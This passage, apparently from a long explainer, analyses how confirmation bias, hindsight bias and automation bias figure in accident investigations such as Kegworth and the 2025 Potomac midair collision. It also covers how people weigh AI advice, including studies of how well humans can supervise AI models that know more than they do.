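The pilots also missed some evidence. The left engine's vibration gauge stayed at its maximum for about three minutes, but neither of them noticed. The gauge had a small pointer next to a digital display of the same colour. The captain also knew that vibration gauges on older aircraft were unreliable, and neither pilot had practised using the new ones to diagnose a fault. In the cabin, many passengers and three attendants saw signs of fire from the left engine. Some of these passengers were puzzled when the captain announced that he had shut down the right engine, but nobody told the pilots. The three attendants said they had not heard him mention the right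 engine.

About seven minutes after the vibration began, the captain began to review what had happened and asked what indications they had actually had. A message from air traffic control interrupted him, and he did not return to the question. By then the reading on the vibration gauge had fallen.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following a published route south along the Potomac River. Its pilot was taking an annual flying test with night vision goggles, and an instructor beside her was handling the radio.

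Most aircraft landing towards the north at this airport fly straight in to runway 1. About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked the jet to switch to runway 33, which aircraft approach from the south-east, across the helicopter route. Homendy, the safety board's chair, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that only 5–7% of northbound arrivals had landed on runway 33 in the previous year. Some Army pilots said they had never met an aircraft landing on runway 33 while flying the route.

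Two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about a CRJ (a type of jet) just south of a bridge and "circling" to runway 33. The crew did not receive the word "circling" because of poor reception. The instructor replied almost at once that he had the traffic in sight. He asked for visual separation, which would make the helicopter crew responsible for keeping clear of the jet. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching from the south. At that distance, it would have looked like a point of light.

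The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives this sequence for the last half-minute:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 26 | An alert in the control tower warns that the two aircraft may collide |
| 20 | The controller asks whether the helicopter crew has the CRJ in sight |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the CRJ, but one of its pilots presses the transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocks part of the message |
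| 15 | The instructor says he has an aircraft in sight and again asks for visual separation |
| 6 | The instructor tells the pilot to move left |

The helicopter crew could hear only "PAT", the start of their call sign, and "CRJ" from the instruction to pass behind the jet, according to Bramble (2026) in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

The instructor's last recorded instruction to the pilot was "kinda come left for me ma'am, I think that's why he's asking". He added that they were out towards the middle, apparently of the river. Moving left would have made sense if the CRJ had been heading for runway 1, because it would have passed to the helicopter's right. But the CRJ was coming from the left, so investigators concluded that he had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. They thought that the lost words, the ambiguous lights and the lack of a built-in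 traffic alert had reinforced the crew's "expectation bias" that the CRJ was heading for runway 1.

The rarity of landings on runway 33 can't fully explain the mistake, because the crew did hear the controller say "runway 33". Suppose the instructor first put the chance of the jet landing there at 6%, and that a controller describing an aircraft bound for runway 1 would say "33" by mistake one time in 100. Hearing "33" should then have raised his estimate to about 86%. Homendy suggested that it might not have because the instructor would have had to stop and think to work out that the jet would cross the river ahead of the helicopter, and he was busy. In the 47 seconds before the controller's first call about the jet, he had reported the helicopter's position, corrected the pilot's steering and altitude, told her when to turn and pointed out a crane.

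In January 2026, the NTSB adopted a statement of probable cause for the midair collision over the Potomac River that put systemic failures first. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, and had not reviewed it regularly or acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The board listed three other causes: the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the overloaded tower team's loss of awareness, and the Army's failure to ensure that its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be. Expectation bias appears in one of the 74 findings the board announced in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), but not in the statement of probable cause.

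### Judging a decision when you know how it ended

Anyone who reads these accounts knows which engine was broken and which light was the jet, and that knowledge can produce hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different people different endings. They rated the ending they had been given as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

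Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge the quality of a decision. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases of injury to patients. The researchers changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they made a temporary injury permanent, the share of "appropriate care" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

Accident investigators face the same problem of hindsight. Trimble attributed the mistake at Kegworth to the pilots' "too rapid reaction". If the first officer had finished the word "left", which was the correct engine, the pilots would have reacted just as fast, and people might have praised them. But Trimble had a good answer to this objection, because both the pilots' training and the airline's manual required them to study all the evidence before shutting down an engine. A rule written before the accident can't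 be a product of hindsight, although an investigator still chooses which rules to cite.

Hindsight also makes the important evidence stand out. The temperature of one pipe at Three Mile Island is easy to notice in an account that leaves out nearly everything else, but in the control room, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

### Does naming a bias explain anything?

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, objects that investigators who name a bias after an accident often just give the outcome a new label. The reasoning can easily become circular. An investigator might say that the instructor failed to see the jet because he had expectation bias, and then cite his failure to see the jet as the evidence that he had it.

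Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticised terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They argued that these terms replace one vague description with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts. The terms also fit almost any failure, so no evidence could show them wrong. Dekker wants investigators to ask why people's actions made sense to them at the time, given their goals and what they knew.

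In the Potomac investigation, the board concluded that the tower supervisor was probably less alert because of his "complacency" and his long time on duty. He had been supervising for more than two hours, and experiments have linked long periods of monitoring to slower detection of problems. But the main sign of his complacency was his failure to notice the traffic building up, which the investigators were trying to explain.

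The board's account of the instructor is more specific. It describes how often aircraft used the runway, which words reached the helicopter, how the lights looked through night vision goggles and where he would have had to turn his head to see the jet. This explanation would lose very little without the phrase "expectation bias". The same is true of the explanation of the controller's actions, which says that he expected the helicopter to stay clear of the jet. Wilson (2026) noted in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that visual separation had repeatedly worked before, so the controller had learned to rely on it.

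Dekker's objection is less persuasive when a label implies a further prediction that could be false. Saying that confirmation bias caused an error implies that the same person would have read the same evidence differently without the earlier commitment. Investigators can't rerun the accident to test this, but they could give other crews the same evidence in a simulator, with and without the mistaken first interpretation. The Potomac investigators asked an experienced Army pilot to fly the route in a simulator, and he reported having too little capacity to attend easily to anything else. This was useful evidence about workload, but it did not test whether an earlier belief changes what a pilot sees.

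### The cases nobody investigates

Accident reports are also a biased sample, because they cover the early commitments to an interpretation that ended badly and leave out the many that ended well. The fire commanders described earlier usually committed to an interpretation within a minute, and investigators never hear about most such decisions.

A pattern that appears in most accidents may therefore not be dangerous. Suppose crews face 10,000 emergencies. They commit early to an interpretation in 9,000, and nine of these end in an accident. They wait in the other 1,000, and three of these end in an accident. Early commitment then appears in nine of the 12 accidents, although waiting is three times as likely to end in one.

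| | Emergencies | Accidents | Accident rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crew commits early | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| Crew waits | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% |

Nine of the 12 accident reports, or 75%, would describe an early commitment. Someone who read only the reports might advise crews to wait, which in this example would triple their risk. (Even this table would not prove that waiting is worse, because crews may wait in the hardest cases.)

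To judge whether a way of thinking is dangerous, we need to know how often people think that way when nothing goes wrong. Investigators sometimes have this information for behaviour. The NTSB examined the tracks of 523 helicopter flights on the part of the route where the collision happened and found that 260 (49%) had exceeded the maximum altitude at some point. The helicopter in the collision was also too high, so the problem went well beyond its crew. No similar figure exists for how often pilots say they have traffic in sight without being sure which aircraft it is.

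Near misses can be compared with accidents. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio with a reactor similar in design to the one at Three Mile Island. As at Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency water when the level in the pressuriser rose. But they discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which had been running at low power, was not damaged. Since two crews at different plants made the same first mistake, the mistake probably had more to do with their instruments and training than with one crew's stubbornness. The comparison is less helpful in explaining why the Davis-Besse crew found the valve so much sooner.

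Kegworth can also be compared with two later fan blade failures, described by Trimble, on aircraft of the same type. Both happened in June 1989, and both crews landed safely. But the crews knew about Kegworth, so we can't tell how they would have reacted without that knowledge.

### What the recordings add

The best reply to these objections is that recorders preserve what the instruments showed and what people said before anyone knew the outcome, so investigators don't have to rely on hindsight or memory.

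On the tower's recording of the Potomac accident, the controller clearly says that the jet is circling and later tells the helicopter to pass behind it. The helicopter's own recording shows that the word "circling" and most of the instruction to pass behind never reached the crew. Someone who had only the tower's recording might wrongly conclude that the crew ignored two warnings.

At Kegworth, the recordings provided a check on the captain's memory. He later said he had suspected the right engine because smoke seemed to be coming from the passenger cabin, which he thought got most of its air from that engine. Trimble doubted that this reasoning had much influence in the few seconds before the captain acted. The captain confirmed the smoke in the cabin only after the shutdown, and he had more likely just accepted the first officer's answer. He may have sincerely remembered a reason that he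 worked out afterwards.

Recordings have gaps, though. The Kegworth recorder stored vibration levels only once every 64 seconds, so investigators needed separate tests to establish that the gauge had reached its maximum within two seconds. More importantly, a recorder can't show whether anyone looked at the gauge or how they interpreted it. On the recording, the first officer begins to say "left" and then changes his answer, and we still don't know why.

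### What would support a claim of confirmation bias?

Recordings can support a claim of confirmation bias if they are combined with other evidence. A convincing report would need to show five things:

1. The person held a particular interpretation before the contrary evidence arrived, preferably from something they said or did at the time.
2. The contrary evidence reached them, and it was diagnostic given what they knew.
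3. They had time to use it.
4. They treated it less favourably than supporting evidence of similar quality, or looked mainly for support.
5. Bias explains this better than the alternatives, such as a misleading instrument, a heavy workload or sound reasoning from false information.

A comparison with people who saw the same evidence without the first interpretation would be the best support for the fifth point. The USS Sides provided a rough comparison of this kind in the Vincennes case, but its crew had also heard the wrong identification. The three accidents in this section meet the requirements to different degrees:

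| Evidence needed | Three Mile Island | Kegworth | Potomac |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier interpretation | Yes, from what the operators did and later said | Yes, on the voice recording | Uncertain, since the instructor never said which aircraft he meant |
| Diagnostic contrary evidence that reached them | Yes, the hot pipe and low pressure | Unclear, since they did not notice the gauge | Partly, since they heard "runway 33" |
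| Time to use it | More than two hours | Two minutes before the shutdown and about 17 more before the left engine failed | Two minutes from the first call |
| Unequal treatment | Probably | Not shown | Possibly, in his last remark |
| Bias a better explanation than the alternatives | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Three Mile Island is the most plausible case of selective weighting. The operators knew about the hot pipe but explained it away, while they seem to have accepted the indicator light without similar doubts. But they had good reason to expect a hot pipe, and their training had given them no reason to distrust the light. Someone who had not already settled on an interpretation might have made the same judgement, at least for the first half-hour.

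The Kegworth pilots tested their diagnosis, got the result they expected and stopped looking. Trimble found no sign on the voice recording that they checked the engine instruments again before shutting down the right engine. This fits premature closure, and they do not seem to have explained anything away. Their behavior would count as confirmation bias only if they would have examined an unwelcome result more carefully, which we can't determine from the recording.

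The Potomac case is the weakest of the three, because investigators had to infer even the instructor's interpretation. They concluded that he had probably picked out the wrong aircraft, but also that his quick first reply may have been automatic. If it was, he may not yet have picked out any aircraft, and so had no identification to defend. His remark six seconds before the collision is the most direct evidence of what he was thinking. The controller had just asked about the jet again, which suggested that something was wrong, and the instructor found an explanation that fit what he already believed about the traffic. Confirmation bias could produce such a response, but he had not heard the instruction to pass behind the jet, and an unbiased person who had also missed it might have guessed the same.

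## How does advice from a machine interact with a person's first judgement?

The crews in these accidents mostly had to interpret instrument readings themselves. Many newer systems also supply an interpretation. Suppose the chemical plant installs a program that labels each leak alarm "sensor fault" or "leak". If the label appears before the operator has thought about the alarm, the operator may adopt it and then look for evidence to support it. If the operator has already blamed the sensor, a wrong "sensor fault" label may reinforce the mistake, or the operator may dismiss a correct "leak" label.

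### When the machine's answer comes first

Research on automation bias began with pilots. In an early study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine gives no alert, as when an operator ignores a falling pressure gauge. In a commission error, they act on a wrong output without checking it against other information, as when an operator closes the valves because the program wrongly displays "leak".

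Aviation Today (2000) described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the engine display gave a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could reveal an engine fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine. They may have trusted the display too much, or doubted themselves, since a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume they missed something. Shutting down an engine that may be healthy can also be sensible if the alternative is to leave a burning one running.

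A pilot who simply obeys the display is deferring to it and is not necessarily looking for confirmation of anything. An anchored pilot would think about the case but stay too close to the display's answer.

If people adjust away from a machine's answer gradually, a deadline should leave them closer to it. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested this with 47 people recruited online, who used ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, to predict whether the student would pass a class. Participants first practised on 15 students and learned the results. They then judged 36 more, with an AI prediction on the screen and 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight of these cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction.

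Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. A quarter of the other predictions were also wrong, but participants rejected only about 10% of them at every time limit. Extra time therefore seems to have helped only when people knew enough to see the mistake.

Rastogi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, but deference could also explain why people accepted so many wrong predictions. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but only 58% of the predictions they saw in the test were correct. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone and believes the 85% figure could reasonably follow the AI, because they should expect it to be right in 79% of their disagreements (if the two make mistakes independently).

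In a second experiment, 479 people had three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked. When the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, people working without it were right 61.8% of the time. People who saw the prediction and had the same 25 seconds to answer were right only 37.5% of the time. A group that saw it but had about 18 seconds was right 36.4% of the time, so the extra time hardly helped. Accuracy rose to 43.8% in a group that had 25 seconds and also learned that the AI's confidence was low. All the groups were about equally accurate overall, at 61% to 62%, because the AI's correct predictions helped people about as much as its mistakes hurt them.

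These experiments did not track which facts people looked at, so they cannot show whether participants then favoured evidence that supported the AI's answer. The best evidence that they might do so comes from the scattered-disc experiment described earlier, in which people gave later evidence more weight if it agreed with a hint.

### Contrary advice separates the explanations

Rastogi and colleagues also offer a mathematical way to distinguish anchoring from confirmation bias. They start with Bayes' rule and raise each part to a power:

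odds afterwards = (odds before)<sup>γ</sup> × (likelihood ratio of the other evidence)<sup>α</sup> × (likelihood ratio of the machine's answer)<sup>β</sup>

If all three powers are 1, the person weighs everything correctly. Giving a gauge reading half its weight, as in the earlier calculation, means setting α to 0.5. An anchored person gives too much weight to the machine's answer (β above 1), and someone with confirmation bias gives too much to their initial belief (γ above 1). As β grows without limit, the person comes to defer completely to the machine.

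Suppose the operator starts at 3 to 1 for a sensor fault and has not yet looked at the gauge. The program is right 80% of the time, whichever explanation is true, so its answer has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of whatever it displays. The operator's probability of a sensor fault should then be:

| | Program displays "sensor fault" | Program displays "leak" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased operator | 92% | 43% |
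| Anchored on the program (β = 2) | 98% | 16% |
| Attached to the first belief (γ = 2) | 97% | 69% |

The two biases look almost identical when the program agrees with the operator. To tell them apart, a study needs to include cases where the program disagrees, because the biases then push the operator in opposite directions.

The model represents confirmation bias narrowly, though, as giving too much weight to the first belief. It leaves out selective weighting because it treats supporting and contrary evidence alike.

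### When the person judges first

When a person has already made a judgement, advice can lead to three kinds of error, which Rosenbacke (2025) named in a study of doctors working with AI:

| Error | The doctor's first judgement | The AI's advice | What the doctor does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True conflict | Wrong | Right | Rejects the advice |
| False conflict | Right | Wrong | Accepts the advice |
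| False confirmation | Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Keeps the first judgement |

Health Education England makes a similar distinction in its guidance for clinicians. It uses "confirmation bias" to mean accepting AI output uncritically because it agrees with one's intuition, and "rejection bias" to mean dismissing output without due consideration because it contradicts that intuition.

In an experiment by Rosenbacke on recurring ear infections, almost no doctors changed a wrong diagnosis when the AI gave the same one, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. This alone does not show bias, because a matching second opinion gives doctors no reason to change their minds. The doctors may still have become overconfident, depending on how often the AI made the same mistakes they did.

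Suppose the operator and the program are each right about 80% of alarms. If they make mistakes independently, both will be wrong in 4% of cases, and the operator should be 94% sure when the program agrees. Now suppose half of the program's mistakes are on alarms the operator also gets wrong, perhaps because both rely on the sensor's fault history. Both will then be wrong in 10% of cases, and the operator should be only 87.5% sure when the program agrees. The operator can't tell from the answers alone how much their mistakes overlap.

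People may prefer a machine that makes mistakes like theirs. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* cites a study in which people agreed more with an AI system that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate one that made different errors, although the second would have been more useful as a check.

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental-health professionals and psychology students written cases and recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants were more likely to trust and accept a recommendation that matched their first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgement.

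The result for trust is more informative than the result for acceptance, since people don't have to change their judgement to accept advice they already agree with. But some distrust of a source that contradicts one's beliefs can be reasonable, as noted earlier, so whether the self-described experts were too sceptical depends on how often they were right when they disagreed with the AI.

### Twenty-eight experts and twenty tissue images

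The most detailed study of false confirmation is the pathology experiment in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. Its 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of a pathology department, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

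The experts first made the estimates alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an estimate from a working AI system on the screen. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the others. In each round, the experts judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. The image blurred when three-quarters of the time had passed, but they could still answer after the countdown ended.

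The experts judged first only in a loose sense, because by the second round they had probably forgotten many of their earlier estimates, and they saw the AI's estimate before giving a new one. Their earlier estimates show how they tended to judge each image, but the experts had no fresh commitment to defend.

The researchers counted an estimate as wrong if it missed the correct figure by more than five percentage points. They selected 216 cases in which the expert's second estimate was wrong and the expert's two estimates and the AI's were all too high or all too low. In these cases, each extra percentage point between the expert's first estimate and the AI's was associated with an extra 0.61 points between the AI's estimate and the expert's second.

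Suppose an expert first estimated 40% and the correct figure was 30%. If the AI estimated 50%, the expert's second estimate would tend to be about 44%, six points below the AI's. If the AI estimated 60%, the expert's second estimate would tend to be about 48%, 12 points below the AI's.

An expert who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI's figure would produce exactly this pattern, without giving any special weight to advice that agreed. The researchers recognised the problem and ran a second analysis, which estimated how heavily the experts weighed their own first figure and the AI's. It covered cases in which both of the expert's estimates were wrong:

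| | AI within 15 points of the first estimate | AI further away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of cases | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts seem to have given the AI's estimate more weight when it was close to their own mistaken estimate, and they were also more confident in those cases. False confirmation would produce this pattern.

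However, the evidence for the difference in weights is weak. The weight of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.17, as large as its difference from 0.43. When two estimates are always close together, it is hard to tell which one the final answer follows. The researchers also required all the estimates to err in the same direction in the first group but not in the second, so the groups differed in more than distance.

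### What the countdown changed

With the countdown, the experts' acceptance of the AI's estimate depended less on how close it was to their own. The coefficient from the first analysis fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. The researchers had expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias. The experts' average reliance on the AI also rose with the countdown, from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it).

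*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* offers two explanations. Experts without a deadline may have had time to reflect and fall back on their usual ways of thinking. Hurried experts may also have accepted the AI's estimate whether or not it matched their own, so that automation bias overshadowed confirmation bias. Both explanations fit the earlier suggestion that people need time to argue against unwelcome evidence.

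A simpler possibility is that both results reflect the same effect. The coefficient would be 0.65 if experts moved 35% of the way towards the AI's estimate, and 0.56 if they moved 44% of the way. If a deadline makes people give the AI more weight at every distance, the coefficient has to fall, even if their preference for agreeing advice stays the same.

The second analysis could have distinguished between these explanations, but the researchers did not report its results separately for timed and untimed images. The two coefficients also have standard errors of 0.04 and 0.05, so the fall of 0.09 could be due to chance. The experiment's evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI is therefore stronger than its evidence that they had less confirmation bias.

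### Giving up a correct judgement

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses the same experiment to study automation bias and anchoring. It extends a short paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). All three papers use data from the same 28 experts and the same 560 estimates made with AI advice, so their results do not independently confirm one another.

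In this analysis, an estimate was correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA sequencing. The experts switched sides to agree with the AI in 67 of the 560 cases. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in the other 38. Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 cases as a 7% rate of automation bias. They cite a review that found rates of 6% to 11% in other areas of medicine.

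The 7% is a share of all the estimates made with advice, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. But some experts might have changed their judgement even without advice, because people's estimates vary from one occasion to the next. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a group that judged the images twice without AI.

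Experts gave up a correct judgement 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. In these cases, their estimates missed the correct figure by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. The researchers concluded that time pressure made the errors more severe but no more frequent. With only 19 errors in each group, and wide variation in their size, the difference in severity could easily be due to chance. A modest difference in frequency could also have gone undetected.

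Relying more on the AI when short of time may have been a good policy. When the experts worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points, while the AI's estimates were the same with or without it. With the AI's help, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it.

The experts could also tell good advice from bad to some extent. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which would protect them from its mistakes but might lead them to reject good advice.

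### A voice that agrees or contradicts

In the pathology experiment, two weeks passed between the first judgement and the advice. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), the advice came moments later. In this study, 81 people, most of them under 35, read eight short descriptions of patients. For each, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, then listened to a recommendation from a voice assistant and chose and rated again. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that four agreed with the participant's first choice and four contradicted it.

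| | After agreement | After contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed the diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to decide | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The results were much the same whether the assistant's voice sounded human or mechanical.

People who abandon their own diagnosis nearly half the time when a machine contradicts it are showing deference, not a stubborn attachment to their first idea. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so we can't tell whether the switches did harm. (Whether people without medical training can judge such advice at all is a separate problem.)

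Röthlingshöfer and colleagues argue that confirmation bias also played a role, because advice that agreed with a person's first judgement raised their confidence much more than advice that contradicted it lowered it. In their view, someone who treated both kinds of advice equally would lose about as much confidence from one as they gained from the other.

But an unbiased person can show the same asymmetry. Suppose someone is 60% sure of one diagnosis and gives each of the other two a 20% chance. They think the assistant is right 70% of the time and that its mistakes are split evenly between the wrong answers. If it agrees with them, their confidence should rise to 88%. If it recommends one of the other diagnoses, the probability of their first choice should fall to 35% and that of the recommended one should rise to 54%. They will then switch to the recommended diagnosis and report 54% confidence.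 Their rating rises 28 points after agreement but falls only six after contradiction, because after contradiction they are rating a different diagnosis.

The better evidence for confirmation bias comes from the 176 trials in which people kept their diagnosis after the assistant contradicted it. Their confidence fell by 0.36 points on average, still much less than confidence rose when the assistant agreed. But these people probably trusted the assistant less to begin with, in which case its agreement would have reassured them less too. The experiment does not compare the effects of agreement and contradiction among people who trusted the assistant equally.

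### Which findings concern which bias?

| Finding | Which came first? | What it mainly concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilots shut down an engine after a false warning | Machine's answer | Deference |
| People with less time accepted more wrong predictions | Machine's answer | Anchoring, possibly deference |
| Mental-health professionals and students trusted matching advice more | Person's judgement | Confirmation |
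| Pathology experts gave nearby advice more weight | Person's judgement, two weeks earlier | Confirmation, with weak evidence |
| Pathology experts moved closer to the AI's estimate under a countdown | Person's judgement, two weeks earlier | Anchoring or deference |
| Pathology experts gave up correct judgements | Person's judgement, two weeks earlier | Deference |
| Voice-assistant users changed their diagnosis when contradicted | Person's judgement | Deference |
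| Voice-assistant users gained more confidence than they lost | Person's judgement | Possibly confirmation |

A deadline seems to make people rely more on a machine's answer, at least in the pathology and student-prediction experiments. Rosbach and colleagues note that results from other studies are mixed, with some finding that people rely on machines less when time is short.

If a hurried operator does rely more on the program, this would help when the operator has wrongly blamed the sensor and the program correctly displays "leak". It would do harm if the program also wrongly indicated a sensor fault, because the operator would then have even less reason to check the pressure gauge.

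## Can people check an AI system that knows more than they do?

An operator who doubts the program's label can look at the pressure gauge. People who review an AI system's answers about law, medicine or software often have no comparable way to check them, because they would need the system's knowledge to recognise its mistakes. Researchers call the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors "scalable oversight".

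Suppose a system answers two-choice questions and is right 75% of the time. A supervisor who knows this should start with odds of 3 to 1 that the system's answer is right. If the supervisor alone would be right 55% of the time, their own opinion has a likelihood ratio of only 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.2. When the two disagree, the system is still right 71% of the time (if they make mistakes independently), so the supervisor should accept its answer. A supervisor who always does this will be right 75% of the time but will never catch an error. The problem grows as systems improve, because overruling a system that is right 95% of the time requires evidence with a likelihood ratio above 19.

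### Cross-examining the model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, put people in roughly this position. In their first study, 192 people recruited online answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI model's direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They made a first guess, questioned the model freely and answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

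Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all the model's direct answers. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, but the overall score implies that they incorrectly answered about 100 of the 576 it had got right.

Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught mistakes. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up, or seems to have picked it by accident. In the other 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. This approach would fail with a model whose mistakes were consistent with one another.

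Reading both arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong, but the overall scores were 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. A benefit limited to those questions is hard to detect in an overall score. If the arguments raised accuracy by 16 points on the quarter of questions the model got wrong and had no effect on the rest, the overall score would rise by only four points.

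The arguments may have worked by making people more sceptical in general. After the conversation, participants' odds on the model's answer had typically risen about fivefold without the arguments and about threefold with them. This difference did not clearly depend on whether the model was right. But Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy where the model was right, so the extra scepticism seems to have done little harm.

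### Twenty minutes of research

The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they gave a probability before seeing an answer from OpenAI's model GPT-4, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

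The lists did not help. Freelancers with the lists were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful. For instance, one suggestion for a Lojban translation was to check whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both possible answers began with those words, so the check had a likelihood ratio of 1.

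In both groups, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. This happened even among freelancers who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even if the claim was irrelevant to the choice between the two answers.

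Someone who weighs evidence properly will sometimes be misled, but on average their confidence in wrong answers should fall as they learn more. The rise therefore suggests bias. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, and it could have been wrong on those because the material online about them was misleading. A study could test this by checking whether people who researched the same 12 questions without knowing GPT-4's answer also became confident in the wrong one.

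Ten other people researched the 48 questions without help from AI and averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. With so few people, the average is uncertain, but it suggests that seeing GPT-4's answer added little.

Seeing the system's answer first may also have made its errors harder to notice. If a person is right 73% of the time and makes mistakes independently of a system that is right 75% of the time, the two will disagree on 38.5% of questions. Those disagreements will include 73% of the system's errors. The person still shouldn't overrule the system, which is right in 53% of the disagreements, but they know which answers need a closer look. Someone who lets the system's answer guide their research loses much of this warning.

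### Why earlier results looked better

A 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging. People who could talk to a model did better than people alone or the model alone on both factual exam questions and reading comprehension.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages than people who answered wrongly (4.5 on average, against 5.6). The gap was larger when the experiment was repeated (3.6 against 5.8). If people had reached correct answers through skilled cross-examination, the pattern should have been the reverse. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so it will become less useful as models learn more.

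The message counts don't prove this explanation, because hard questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. On reading comprehension, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy, so the explanation accounts for only half of the original success.

### Stronger models

The models in Recchia's experiments date from 2023. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could still add anything to a newer model. It compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on tasks that included factual questions, long documents and spotting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the items, and the majority answer among the people was right on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached only about 78%. Rules that used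 each side's confidence reached only 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on items where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from items where the model was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. But on one of the three sets of deception items, people did about as well as the model, scoring 83% to its 82%.

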